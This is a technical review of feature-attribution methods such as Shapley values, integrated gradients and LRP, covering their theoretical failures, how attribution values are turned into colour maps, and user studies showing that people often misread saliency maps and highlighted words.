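In f, the ears and whiskers are redundant. Either one alone has the same effect as both together, so removing only the ears doesn't change the score. In g, they are jointly necessary, so removing the ears lowers the score by all 4 points. Equal brightness on the map therefore doesn't mean that removing any one of the three parts would do equal damage. Removing the ears does less damage than removing the collar in f, and twice as much in g.

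A feature's value can differ from the effect of removing it by any amount. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both linear, so the values for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of each model's values. The model 2f − g therefore gives each part 2 × 2 − 2 = 2 points. It scores the full picture 6 and the picture without ears 10, so removing the ears raises the score by 4. In the model 2g − f, which also has the values (2, 2, 2), removing the ears lowers the score by 8. Other weights that add up to 1 also give the ears a value of 2, and they can produce any removal effect.

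A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all orders of adding features, not the effect of removing it, so 2 points is the correct value for the ears in both models. But the removal effect has little weight in this average. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that the effect of changing one feature is only one of the many contributions averaged. Removing the ears from a full picture reverses the step in which they are added last, and with d features that step has a weight of 1/d. In a picture divided into 200 regions, the effect of removing a region has a weight of half a percent.

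### What the symmetry axiom guarantees

The symmetry axiom, one of the properties that define Shapley values, gives interchangeable features equal values: if v(S with i) = v(S with j) for every set S that contains neither i nor j, then R_i = R_j. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, quote a 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko that puts the axiom in terms of influence: two feature values with an identical influence on the prediction get contributions of equal size. The axiom can seem to guarantee the converse, that features with equal values have equal influence.

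It is easy to read this backwards, as if equal contributions implied identical influence. They don't, and the reason is visible in the formula for the difference between two Shapley values:

R_i − R_j = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)!] × [v(S with i) − v(S with j)]

The sum covers every set S of the other features. If two features are interchangeable, every term is zero, but their values are equal whenever the terms cancel. For the ears and the collar in f, the sets are the empty set and the whiskers, each with a weight of one half. The score is 4 with the ears alone and 2 with the collar alone, a difference of 2. When the whiskers are present, adding the ears brings the score to 4 and adding the collar brings it to 6, a difference of −2. The differences cancel, so the values match, even though the ears and the collar don't have the same effect with either set. In g the differences are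 −2 and 2, which also cancel.

With 20 features, two are interchangeable only if they have the same effect when added to each of the 2^18 = 262,144 subsets of the other 18. Their Shapley values are equal if a weighted sum of the differences in effect is zero, so two features can tie without being interchangeable. In both cat models, the tie between the ears and the whiskers is correct, but their tie with the collar is misleading.

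When a model multiplies its inputs, all of its features can receive equal credit. Kumar and colleagues consider a score f(x) that is the product of d independent features, each with an average of 0. If the method averages over even one missing feature, the expected product is 0. The score therefore changes only when the last feature is added, and every feature gets f(x)/d, whatever its own value. With inputs of 1, 2 and 10, the score is 20 and each feature gets 6.67.

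How misleading the equal values are depends on what "influence" means. The three features do have equal effects when removed, since replacing any one input with its average of 0 reduces the score to 0, but that effect is 20, not 6.67. The score's sensitivity to each feature varies widely. Raising the first input by 1 doubles the score to 40, while raising the third by 1 increases it only to 22.

Kumar and colleagues argue that features with equal Shapley values can have unequal influence because of the additivity axiom, a form of linearity that they consider hard to justify outside additive models. Without this axiom, other rules would satisfy the remaining axioms, including one that gives nothing to features that never change the score and splits the total equally among the rest. That rule would be useless for a linear model, since every feature with any effect would get the same value.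 They argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative for non-additive models.

That claim is too general, as an example from Kumar and colleagues shows. Suppose a species of beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has either of two mutations. A person explaining the long wings would name the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. Kumar and colleagues object that Shapley values would split the credit among all three. But for a beetle with both mutations, the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6, so the temperature still ranks first, as it would in the person's explanation. The proportions don't match the effects of removing one factor at a time, because removing either mutation alone changes nothing.

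### Reporting interactions and groups

If one number per feature is too few, a method could also report an interaction index, which gives each pair of features a number equal to the effect of adding both minus the effects of adding each alone. For the ears and whiskers, this is 4 − 4 − 4 = −4 in f and 4 − 0 − 0 = 4 in g. A negative number indicates that the features are redundant, and a positive one indicates that each adds more when the other is present. In these two models, adding half the interaction to the ears' value of 2 gives the correct removal effect, 0 in f and 4 in g.

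This is a real improvement, but it costs a lot of numbers. A picture with 100 regions has 4,950 pairs, and nobody has a good way to colour pairs on a photograph. Pairs may also be too few. Compare the scores

6ewk and 3(ew + ek + wk) − (e + w + k)

Both models give the full picture a score of 6 and each part a Shapley value of 2. With more than two features, a pair's interaction index is an average over the sets of other features that may be present. That index is 3 for every pair in both models. But removing the ears lowers the score by 6 points in the first model and by 5 in the second. We would need an index for triples to tell the models apart.

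Another option is to assign values to groups of features. In g, removing the ears, the whiskers or both lowers the output by 4 points, and no two individual values for the ears and whiskers can match all three effects. If each feature gets a value of 4, their sum overstates the effect of removing both by 4 points. If each gets 2, the sum is correct, but the effect of each single removal is understated by 2 points. Any other choice also has a total error of at least 4 points, and the same bound holds for f.

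*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches a similar but more general conclusion. It proves that ordinary feature attributions cannot represent some very simple functions, even with only one group of correlated features, and it offers a positive result for grouped attributions. For g, a grouped attribution can assign 4 points to the ears and whiskers together, counted only when both are present, and 2 points to the collar. These two numbers predict the effect of every possible removal. The same scheme works for f but needs overlapping groups: 4 for the ears, 4 for the whiskers, −4 for the two together and 2 for the collar. A simpler map that showed the ears and whiskers as one patch worth 4 points would correctly predict the effect of removing that patch for either model, but it wouldn't distinguish the two models.

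In *A-FMI*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) make a related case for using image features larger than pixels. They argue that neighbouring pixels share much of their information, and that small changes in such redundant features can greatly change the values assigned to them. They therefore assign values to the grids of detector responses in a network's last convolutional layer, which they expect to overlap less.

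### Copies and correlated features

The redundancy in f is part of the model. Redundancy in the data causes a different problem, because features that always occur together make it unclear how many features there are.

Kumar and colleagues describe a model with features A, B and C, where C is an exact copy of B in all the data. We could rewrite the model to use B in place of C and remove C from the input without changing any prediction on real data. But this would change the conditional Shapley values, which average over inputs that match the known features. Suppose that whiskers appear twice in the input to g, and that knowing either entry is as good as knowing both. The ears now complete the pair in two thirds of all orders, so their value rises from 2 to 2.67, while the value of each whisker entry falls to 0.67. The ears now look four times as important as either whisker entry, although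 ears and whiskers were tied before the duplication.

Adding the two entries doesn't restore the tie, since they total only 1.33. In f, the same duplication gives the ears and each of the two whisker entries 1.33, so the error is in the opposite direction, with the whiskers' total twice that of the ears.

Kumar and colleagues say this matters in fairness audits. If B is a sensitive attribute and C a harmless-looking one that matches it perfectly, an auditor who lists both will get different numbers from one who lists only B. They discuss a remedy by Frye and colleagues, who drop the symmetry requirement and average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. A copy that comes later in the causal chain then gets zero, and the other values stay as they were. Kumar and colleagues consider this remedy seriously limited because its answer depends on how much the user already knows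 about the causes.

The interventional version of Shapley values gives no credit to features that the model doesn't use, but it has to run the model on impossible inputs. If a third column in the data is always the product of the first two, the calculation will combine one row's values for the first two columns with another row's product. No such row was in the training data. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated on real data but not on the artificial rows, so that the resulting explanations looked fair.

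Correlation also affects which model a developer gets. If two features a and b are always equal, the scores 2a, 2b and a + b agree on every real input. At a = b = 1, with a baseline of zero, their attributions are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). Chance in training may determine which of the three scores a network learns. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) compares ranking a collinear pair to flipping a coin, and argues that under such collinearity no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order, not that the attributions sum to the change in score from the baseline.

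The proposed remedy is to average Shapley values over an ensemble of models. In the example, averaging over 2a and 2b gives (1, 1), which is stable but describes neither model. An equal highlight on such a map means that the models rely on both features equally on average, even if each model relies on only one. The paper, a preprint by independent researchers, reports 305 theorems checked with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. These checks protect against errors in the logic but can't show that the definitions suit practice.

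Two features can also receive equal values when one corrects the other. Suppose an X-ray network measures the brightness of a spot on the lung, which depends on both disease and exposure, and subtracts the brightness of an empty corner, which depends only on exposure. The weights are 1 and −1, so a gradient map that ignores signs gives the spot and the corner equal values, but the corner by itself has no statistical association with disease. Features like the corner are known as suppressor variables. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists gradients, LRP, LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients among the methods that give them importance.

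However, the network does use the corner, and changing the brightness there would change the score. The map accurately shows a developer which parts of the image the network uses, but it would mislead a doctor who took a bright patch to be a sign of disease.

### One feature, two local behaviours

Attribution values can mislead even when a model has only one feature, so that no features interact or overlap. Kumar and colleagues use the score 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A person with x = 1 scores 2. The average score is 0, and x gets the whole difference, a value of 2. The score peaks at x = 1, so any change to x would lower it, but the person might conclude from the positive value that raising x further would raise the score.

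In a second model, the score is 2x. A person with x = 1 again scores 2, the average score is again 0, and x again gets an attribution of 2. Raising x to 1.5 increases the score to 3 in this model but lowers it to 1.75 in the first. Any method that satisfies completeness relative to the average score must attribute the whole difference of 2 to x in both models, because x is the only feature, so the attribution doesn't show whether raising x would increase or decrease this person's score.

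Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that any complete and linear attribution method can fail to improve on random guessing when someone uses it to infer how a model behaves. Such methods include integrated gradients and SHAP, the best-known software for estimating Shapley values. The result holds for moderately rich classes of models, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. For example, if a test based on the attributions correctly flags 80% of the models that have some behaviour, but is no better than guessing, it also wrongly flags 80% of the models that lack it.

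The proof uses the same construction as the two scores above. It starts with two opposite behaviours near the input, such as a score that rises with x and one that falls. A model is built for each behaviour, and both models are adjusted far from the input until their scores at the input and their average scores match. The attributions must then match too, because of completeness. The argument extends to several features because a model can be a sum of one-feature scores, in which case integrated gradients and Shapley values give each feature the attribution it would have if it were the only one.

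This construction assumes that the models are flexible enough to change far from the input without changing near it. It also assumes that the baseline includes inputs outside that neighbourhood, where the adjustment can be made. Linear models don't meet the first assumption because they have the same slope everywhere. For a linear model, dividing a feature's attribution by its distance from the baseline gives exactly that slope.

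The theorem shows what can happen in the worst case, but it doesn't show that trained networks often contain such misleading pairs. *Sum-of-Parts* criticizes it differently, arguing that a linear summary unsurprisingly fails for highly non-linear models and that its own result is more troubling because it concerns very simple functions. The parabola suggests that this criticism underrates the theorem, since the construction already works with a simple curve.

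Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding on a concrete task. Running the model many times can then work better than a complicated attribution method. The person with x = 1 could run the model at 0.9 and 1.1 to see how the output changes. The plain gradient would also help, since at x = 1 it is 0 for the parabola and 2 for the line. The theorem doesn't cover the gradient because it doesn't satisfy completeness.

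### Irrelevant features with large values

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) dispute the ranking itself, using a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. The set is irreducible if removing any member breaks the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible sufficient set, and otherwise irrelevant.

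One of their examples has three yes-or-no features. If x₁ is 1, the classifier outputs x₂, and if x₁ is 0, it outputs x₃. For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. Fixing x₁ and x₂ guarantees this result, so x₃ is irrelevant. But if we calculate the Shapley values by averaging over all possible values of the missing features, x₃ gets 1/8, compared with −1/4 for x₁ and −3/8 for x₂. x₃ gets a nonzero value because the calculation includes orders in which x₃ is added before x₁, when the output could still depend on x₃.

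An irrelevant feature can have the largest Shapley value, as in a decision tree given by Marques-Silva and Huang. The tree has four features and outputs 1 only when x₁ is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four are 0, the output is 0. Changing x₂, x₃ or x₄ alone would flip the output to 1. But as long as those three stay at 0, the output is 0 whatever x₁ is, so x₁ is irrelevant. Its Shapley value is 0.172, while the other three features get −0.120 each. A map that ignored the signs would show x₁ as brighter than the three features that determine the output.

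x₁ has a nonzero Shapley value for a sensible reason. Only three of the 16 inputs have an output of 1, and x₁ is 0 in all three, so learning that x₁ is 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. Someone defending Shapley values could add that the signs are correct, because x₁ pushed the output towards 1 and the other features pulled it back to 0. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this because x₁ plays no role in setting the prediction to 0 or in changing it. They also found functions in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one whose Shapley value has the same sign.

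To see how common these failures are, they checked every possible input to all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. In 11.9%, a relevant feature got a value of zero for at least one input. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature had the largest value, as in the decision tree.

These percentages count a function as a failure if even one of its 16 inputs goes wrong. The rates are lower for individual predictions. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 105,184 of 1,048,544 predictions, or about 10%, and ranked first in about 0.16%. The counts show that the failures aren't limited to a few unusual functions, but they don't give an error rate for real maps, because the set of all possible four-feature functions isn't a representative sample of the models that people train.

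*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs other classifiers in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score. Approximate scores may also rank features differently from exact ones. When Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP software with exact calculations on models small enough to allow them, the two rankings almost never matched.

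Whether this refutes Shapley values depends on what someone wants to know. The 0.172 for x₁ correctly measures how much the feature shifted the expected output on average, but it misleads a patient who asks what would have to change for a different diagnosis.

### Changing the game

The critics have since proposed a repair that replaces the function v in the Shapley formula but can keep the averaging over orders. This function is called the characteristic function or, more loosely, the game. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes new characteristic functions, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the reported flaws solely to the usual choice of v, which is the average output when only the features in S are known.

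The new game is based on sufficiency. In a simple version, v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 if it doesn't. A feature gets credit only when adding it turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. In the four-feature decision tree, x₁ never does this and gets 0, while x₂, x₃ and x₄ get 1/3 each.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out properties that such a game should have. A feature's score should be zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The game should also work when the outputs aren't numbers, as with the classes "greyhound" and "soup bowl", which have no average. A drawback is that the scores take a lot of computation. Huang and Marques-Silva had already argued that a quick way to calculate scores that respect relevance is unlikely to exist, even for a family of logic circuits whose ordinary Shapley values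 can be calculated quickly. If it did exist, a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard would be easy.

The repair deals with irrelevant features, but it doesn't distinguish redundant features from jointly necessary ones. Suppose one classifier outputs "cat" if it detects ears or whiskers, and another only if it detects both. For a picture with both parts, the sufficiency game assigns one half each to the ears and the whiskers in either classifier, even though removing the ears would change only the second classifier's output. The classifiers do differ in the sufficient sets used to compute the scores. The first has two irreducible sets, one containing the ears and the other the whiskers, while the second has a single irreducible set containing both.

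## How values become colours and how people read them

People who use attribution maps usually see highlight intensity, the brightness or colour strength that software produces from the attributions, rather than the attributions themselves. This processing can change which of two parts of the input looks more important, and people also misread colours in predictable ways.

### From numbers to colours

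Suppose the attributions for the class "cat" in a photograph of a cat are 8 for the ears, 4 for the whiskers, 2 for the paws, 0 for the floor and −4 for a dog's leash, which counts against "cat". The table gives each part's colour strength, from 0 (no colour) to 1 (full colour), under four displays.

| Display | Ears | Whiskers | Paws | Floor | Leash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values, divided by the largest | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
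| Positive values only, divided by the largest | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute values, clipped at 4, divided by 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Lowest value set to 0, highest to 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |

The displays differ partly in how they treat negative numbers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) draws maps both with absolute values and with different colours for positive and negative attributions. With absolute values, the whiskers and the leash look equally important, which misleads a reader who assumes everything bright is evidence for "cat". If the software keeps only positive values, the leash looks as irrelevant as the floor. *Expresso-AI* (2026), which makes heatmaps for networks that diagnose depression from video, lists positive, negative, signed and absolute displays and presents the absolute one.

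Colour photographs need another step because each pixel has three input values, for red, green and blue, and therefore three attributions to combine into one. Suppose one pixel has the attributions (3, −3, 0) and another has (1, 1, 1). If the software adds them up, the pixels get 0 and 3. If it takes the largest absolute value, they get 3 and 1, which reverses their order. Only adding keeps the map's total equal to the total of the original attributions.

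A few pixels often have extreme values. If one pixel has an attribution of 100 and no other exceeds 5, dividing by the largest leaves the rest of the picture almost blank. Software can avoid this by clipping, which means replacing every value beyond a limit with the limit itself. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) clips values below the 80th percentile and above the 99th, then rescales the result to between 0 and 1. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, about 40,000 pixels then share the weakest colour and about 500 share the strongest. Those 500 look the same only because they all passed the upper limit, and one could have ten times the attribution of another.

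Clipping from below also distorts the values between the limits. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) gives the general formula, with limits L and H taken from two percentiles of a whole set of maps:

N(u) = 0 if u ≤ L; (u − L) / (H − L) if L < u < H; 1 if u ≥ H

With L = 1 and H = 5, attributions of 2 and 3 become 0.25 and 0.5. The second was 1.5 times the first but now looks twice as strong. The map therefore preserves the order of the attributions but not their ratios.

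The last row of the table uses min–max rescaling, which subtracts the map's lowest value and divides by its range. If the map has both positive and negative attributions, this moves zero, so the floor, which had no effect on the score, gets a third of full colour. *Deep interpretable architecture for plant diseases classification* (2019) applied min–max rescaling to several methods. Values from Grad-CAM and the plain gradient bunched near 0, but those from two versions of LRP formed a bell shape around 0.5. This is probably because LRP gives both positive and negative values, and most of the pixels near 0.5 had attributions near zero before rescaling.

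Software may also smooth or enlarge the map. If one pixel has an attribution of 9 and its neighbours have 0, averaging over blocks of three by three pixels spreads it into nine pixels of 1 each. The total is unchanged, but the peak is a ninth as high. Enlarging the map adds values that the method never calculated. For example, Grad-CAM might produce a grid of 7 by 7 cells for a picture 224 pixels wide, so each cell covers 1,024 pixels, and the software fills in a gradual transition between neighbouring cells. Halfway between a cell with 4 and a cell with 0, the reader sees the colour for 2. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) switches off its blur when comparing ways of rescaling because the differences are easier to see without it.

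Coarse and fine maps fail on different features. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which plain gradient maps were the worst method for people studying a biased classifier and the best for people studying a leaf classifier. It suggests this is because gradients break a large important patch into many specks, so a viewer can't tell whether the network used the patch or some combination of small details. The leaf classifier did use small details. Grad-CAM and occlusion maps were too coarse to pick them out, and people seemed to take longer to notice them with those maps.

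### Rescaling hides the size of the effect

Suppose two photographs each have two highlighted features, with attributions of 0.2 and 0.1 points of class score in the first and 4 and 2 in the second. If the software divides each map by its own largest value, both maps show 1 and 0.5 and look identical, even though the features in the second photograph contributed twenty times as much. In a classifier with two classes, adding 0.2 to one class's score multiplies that class's odds by about 1.2, while adding 4 multiplies them by about 55.

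Within each photograph, the colours show relative attribution correctly. The first feature had twice the attribution of the second and looks twice as strong. But every map has a brightest part, so the reader can't tell whether that part mattered much at all. The developer from the first section, who wants to know whether a time stamp is too minor to worry about, could see a bright time stamp on one X-ray because nothing else there had much effect either.

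*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) describes this problem and recommends a common scale. Its software divides every map in a set by the same number, preferably the 99th percentile over the whole set, because the overall maximum may be an outlier. *Expresso-AI* similarly uses one scale for a whole video clip, chosen so that 98% of the attributions fall within the colour range. A faint frame then has smaller attributions than a bright one.

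A common scale makes small values hard to compare, though. If 4 is full colour, the features in the first photograph get colour values of 0.05 and 0.025, and few people could see that one is twice the other. A colour bar with numbers beside each separately scaled map would solve both problems, provided that people read it and the numbers mean the same thing in every picture. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* assumes that magnitudes from one method should be comparable across images. This is reasonable for methods that measure points of score but harder to defend for Grad-CAM, whose unit depends on how the network pools its grids.

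### A faint region can outweigh a bright one

Suppose one photograph has two highlighted regions. The first has 100 pixels with attributions of 0.02 each, and the second has 10 pixels with attributions of 0.1 each. If the display makes brightness proportional to attribution, the second region is five times as bright. But if the method satisfies completeness, a region's contribution is the sum of its attributions, so the first region contributed 100 × 0.02 = 2 points and the second contributed 10 × 0.1 = 1.

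Both comparisons are correct, because each pixel in the small region contributed more, but the large region contributed twice as much in total. A person who asks whether the wall or the watermark mattered more wants to compare whole regions, but the colours show the contributions of individual pixels. To compare the regions by eye, she would have to multiply each one's brightness by its area.

A pixel's brightness also depends on the picture's resolution. If the small region had twice the resolution in each direction and still contributed 1 point, its 40 pixels would average 0.025. It would then be barely brighter than the large region, although the object and its effect on the score were the same.

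Colouring each region by its total would correctly make the large region's colour twice as strong as the small one's. But the large region also covers ten times the area, so anyone who judges by the overall amount of colour would see a ratio of 20 to 1. LIME maps have this problem when they give one value to a whole patch of an image. Readers should count area in a map of pixels but not in a map of patches, where the value already includes it, even though both maps look like coloured photographs.

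### Display settings change people's judgements

In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) tested whether such display choices affect what people conclude. They made Grad-CAM maps for photographs and recruited 90 people, 49 through an online platform and 41 college students. A third saw heatmaps, a third contour lines, and a third masks that showed only the pixels above a threshold. In each of 60 trials, participants saw nine versions of one map that differed only in their clipping limits or threshold, and picked those that captured a named object well.

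People accepted more versions of a map the better it overlapped with the object, and this number rose almost twice as fast for heatmaps and contours as for masks. One participant accepted six heatmaps of a polar bear, apparently ignoring the fainter colour around it, while another who saw masks accepted only three. So people use degrees of brightness when they have them. They also accepted more versions of maps that spilled over the object (3.6 of nine on average) than of maps that covered too little of it (2.4).

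For heatmaps, the lower clipping limit most strongly influenced whether people accepted a version. A designer could therefore make a map look more convincing by raising that limit until the spill disappears, without changing the model or the attributions. However, Zhao and colleagues asked whether a map fitted an object, not which part of the object mattered more to the network.

### Highlighted words

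Text is a simpler case, because each word has one attribution and one colour. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested directly whether people read a word's importance correctly from its colour. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences each, with every word in a shade of red, and told them that a model was judging whether the reviews were positive or negative. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shades were random and differed between participants, which let the researchers separate the effect of the colour from the effects of the word and the sentence.

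Colour had by far the largest effect, and stronger colour generally meant a higher rating. But several things that should have made no difference also changed the ratings:

- Longer words got higher ratings at the same colour, up to about eight letters, after which ratings fell again. Schuff and colleagues think that the initial rise comes from the larger coloured box around a longer word.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
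- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, probably because participants mixed in their own view of which words reveal a reviewer's opinion.
- A word got a lower rating if more of the other words in its sentence had stronger colours.
- Ratings crept upwards over the 150 sentences.

Readers judged a word's colour relative to the other words, much as software rescales the colours in each image. One participant gave "Best" a 2 because other words in the sentence were a deeper red. Another gave a red full stop a 3 because a full stop didn't seem important. Participants also tended to treat very pale words as if they had no colour, and so read a small attribution as none.

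A second experiment used German sentences, 25 participants and a model that supposedly checked facts. It confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and order of presentation, but not of the other words' colours. Capital letters, grammatical role and a word's position in the sentence also had an effect. In a third experiment, 60 people saw English reviews with real attributions from integrated gradients instead of random ones. Word length was the only distortion to appear in all three experiments.

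These results weaken the claim that equal highlighting means equal influence much more than they weaken the claim that stronger highlighting means more influence. Colour dominates the ratings, so people will usually still rate a dark word higher than a pale one. But they can rate two words of the same shade differently because one has three letters and the other eight.

Schuff and colleagues also tried two corrections in the third experiment. In one, they predicted which words people would overrate or underrate with the statistical model from their first experiment, and adjusted the colours step by step to compensate. In the other, they replaced the colours with bars above the words. The bars all had the same width and a visible top and bottom, so long words no longer got more ink and readers could compare each bar with a fixed maximum.

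The bars removed the effect of word length. The adjusted colours removed the upward drift over the session, but replaced the distortion from word length with a different one. Neither correction helped with most of the other factors, and the bars did not remove the effect of a word's rank within its sentence, as the researchers had expected. Bars are still the better choice for comparing two words, since they fix the one distortion that kept recurring. It is less clear how to use them for photographs, where each pixel's position is part of the information.

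Neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) repeated the task with 150 sentences from Wikipedia and analysed ratings from 100 people, of whom 64 saw random colours and 36 saw attributions from SHAP. Word length and order of presentation again distorted the ratings. With random colours, people rated a moderately coloured word such as "York" as more important if "New" before it had a stronger colour. If the neighbour was unrelated, its strong colour made the word seem less important.

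With the SHAP attributions, by contrast, the word on the right of a phrase could raise or lower the rating of its partner. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this is because SHAP values for neighbouring words depend on each other. They regard the study only as proof that such effects exist in one plausible setting, English text read by crowdworkers. Anyone correcting for neighbouring words would have to measure the effect again for each method and audience.

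### Judging which of two things mattered more

The ratings of highlighted words show how people read colours, but not whether they reach correct conclusions about a real network. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested this with a choice between two concepts. They wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, such as the word "cab" at the bottom of a picture of a cab. They trained four networks on versions of these pictures that differed in how often a random word replaced the correct caption, then tested each network on pictures without captions. If a network still did well, it had relied on the picture and not the caption.

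The human experiment used two of the networks, one trained with captions that were always correct and one with captions that were always random. Fifty workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each did six tasks about a single network, one for each combination of the three classes and two kinds of map (integrated gradients and SmoothGrad). In each task, the worker saw four pictures with their maps, then rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network on 10-point scales, and their own confidence on a 5-point scale.

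People using the maps correctly identified the more important of the two concepts 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they saw no significant difference between picture and caption or rated the wrong one higher. For cabs, both networks had relied mainly on the picture, yet people thought the caption was more important for the network trained with correct captions and saw no difference for the other. People were very confident in their answers about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one kind of map led people to the right answer, the other kind didn't.

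With 300 tasks, the 52% is uncertain by about six percentage points either way, even if we treat all the answers as independent. People may have done slightly better than guessing, but not by enough to be useful.

It is less clear what went wrong. People had to compare a small caption with a large picture, and colouring individual pixels makes that comparison difficult. The correct answer was also based on accuracy over many pictures, so it measured reliance, while each map explained a single score. A caption could have affected individual scores even if the network didn't rely on it, as with the watermarks that Clark and colleagues added to pictures of cats and dogs. The experiment can't show whether the maps were inaccurate, people misread accurate maps, or the maps measured something other than reliance. A developer who wants to know what her network relies on would make the same wrong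 decision in each case.

Kim and colleagues used the experiment to argue for their own method, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user defines with example pictures.

### Forecasting what a network will do

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) used a more practical test in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. If maps help people understand a network, people who have seen them should be better at predicting its output on new pictures. They recruited 64 people with technical backgrounds and used a network that looked for 20 kinds of object in photographs. They deliberately kept the network's accuracy below the best possible so that it would have weaknesses to discover.

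Each participant looked at 14 new pictures, seven about cats and seven about horses, and predicted whether the network would report the animal. They saw each new picture beside 12 similar ones from the training data, along with the network's answers for those 12. The network had correctly found the animal in six of them, missed it in three and reported an animal that wasn't there in three. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps for these 12 examples, with red for evidence in favour and blue for evidence against. Independently, half saw bar charts of the network's ten highest class scores, so the four groups saw maps only, scores only, both or neither. Nobody saw a map for the new picture. Participants earned a bonus of 50 pence for each correct prediction.

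Participants with maps got 60.7% of their forecasts right, and those without got 55.1%. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra picture out of 14. Showing participants the scores had no significant effect (p = 0.169) and did not change the effect of the maps. Confidence was about the same in all four groups.

Even 60.7% is a poor result for this set of pictures. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14, correctly in six and wrongly in four, so a participant who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%. The participants could not have known this, but the comparison shows how little they had learned about the network's behaviour from the examples.

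Participants were worst at predicting the network's mistakes. According to the paper's results section, their predictions were right for 79.4% of the pictures in which the network correctly found the animal, 46.9% of its false positives and 36.7% of its false negatives. The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% and 43.8% for the two kinds of mistake and doesn't explain the difference. The figures in the results section fit the average for all participants, 57.9%. Those in the conclusion would fit the average for participants who saw maps, 60.7%, so they may describe only that group. If so, the maps helped mainly with animals that the network missed. However, Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design doesn't support firm conclusions about separate kinds of outcome.

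The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Before each forecast, participants named two or three features they thought the network was sensitive to. Alqaraawi and colleagues sorted the answers into features a map could highlight, such as ears, legs or a saddle, and general properties it couldn't, such as lighting or contrast. Highlightable features made up 83.9% of the answers from participants with maps and 54.6% from those without. For horses, participants with maps mentioned legs, tail, belly and outline far more often, and background and colour less often.

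So people used the maps to pick out features, concluding that the coloured parts mattered. This didn't help them much to predict what the network would report. One reason that Alqaraawi and colleagues give is that a map doesn't show how far the score would fall if a feature were absent. A person who sees a horse's legs in red can't tell whether the score, which runs from 0 to 1, would fall by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.6 if the legs weren't visible. The network reports a horse only when the score is above a threshold, so it will probably still find the horse after a drop of 0.1 but will miss it after a drop of 0.6.

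LRP doesn't measure how much removing a feature would change the network's score. The display also discards the scale, so legs with relevance 0.6 and 0.1 in different maps can be the same red. Alqaraawi and colleagues recommend adding a measure of how much a class depends on a feature in general, such as how sensitive the network's "cat" score is to noses.

The researchers also note that the map is usually almost blank for an animal the network missed, because a map can't highlight evidence that isn't in the picture. If the real cause of an error is poor lighting, they add, no group of pixels can show it, and the highlighted pixels may distract people from looking for it. The experiment covered one network, one attribution method (LRP) and two kinds of animal, so other combinations might do better or worse. The researchers chose LRP after pilot studies in which most participants preferred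 its maps to LIME's.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a better colour scale would help. They recruited 455 people on Mechanical Turk, 78 of whom reported a visual impairment, mostly colour blindness. Each participant saw 16 pictures with maps from LRP, Grad-CAM or LIME and judged whether a network's prediction for each picture was correct. The maps used three colour scales, including Cividis, which was designed for people with impaired colour vision.

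The participants were right 51.4% of the time, close to guessing, although their average confidence was 73%. Labarta and colleagues report that accuracy did not differ significantly between the colour scales, but the tests they cite compare people with and without visual impairments, not the scales. Any advantage of a better scale would also be hard to detect when everyone is close to guessing. There is clearer evidence that participants with visual impairments were less confident and found the task harder, and that Cividis widened the gap in confidence compared with an ordinary blue-white-red scale.

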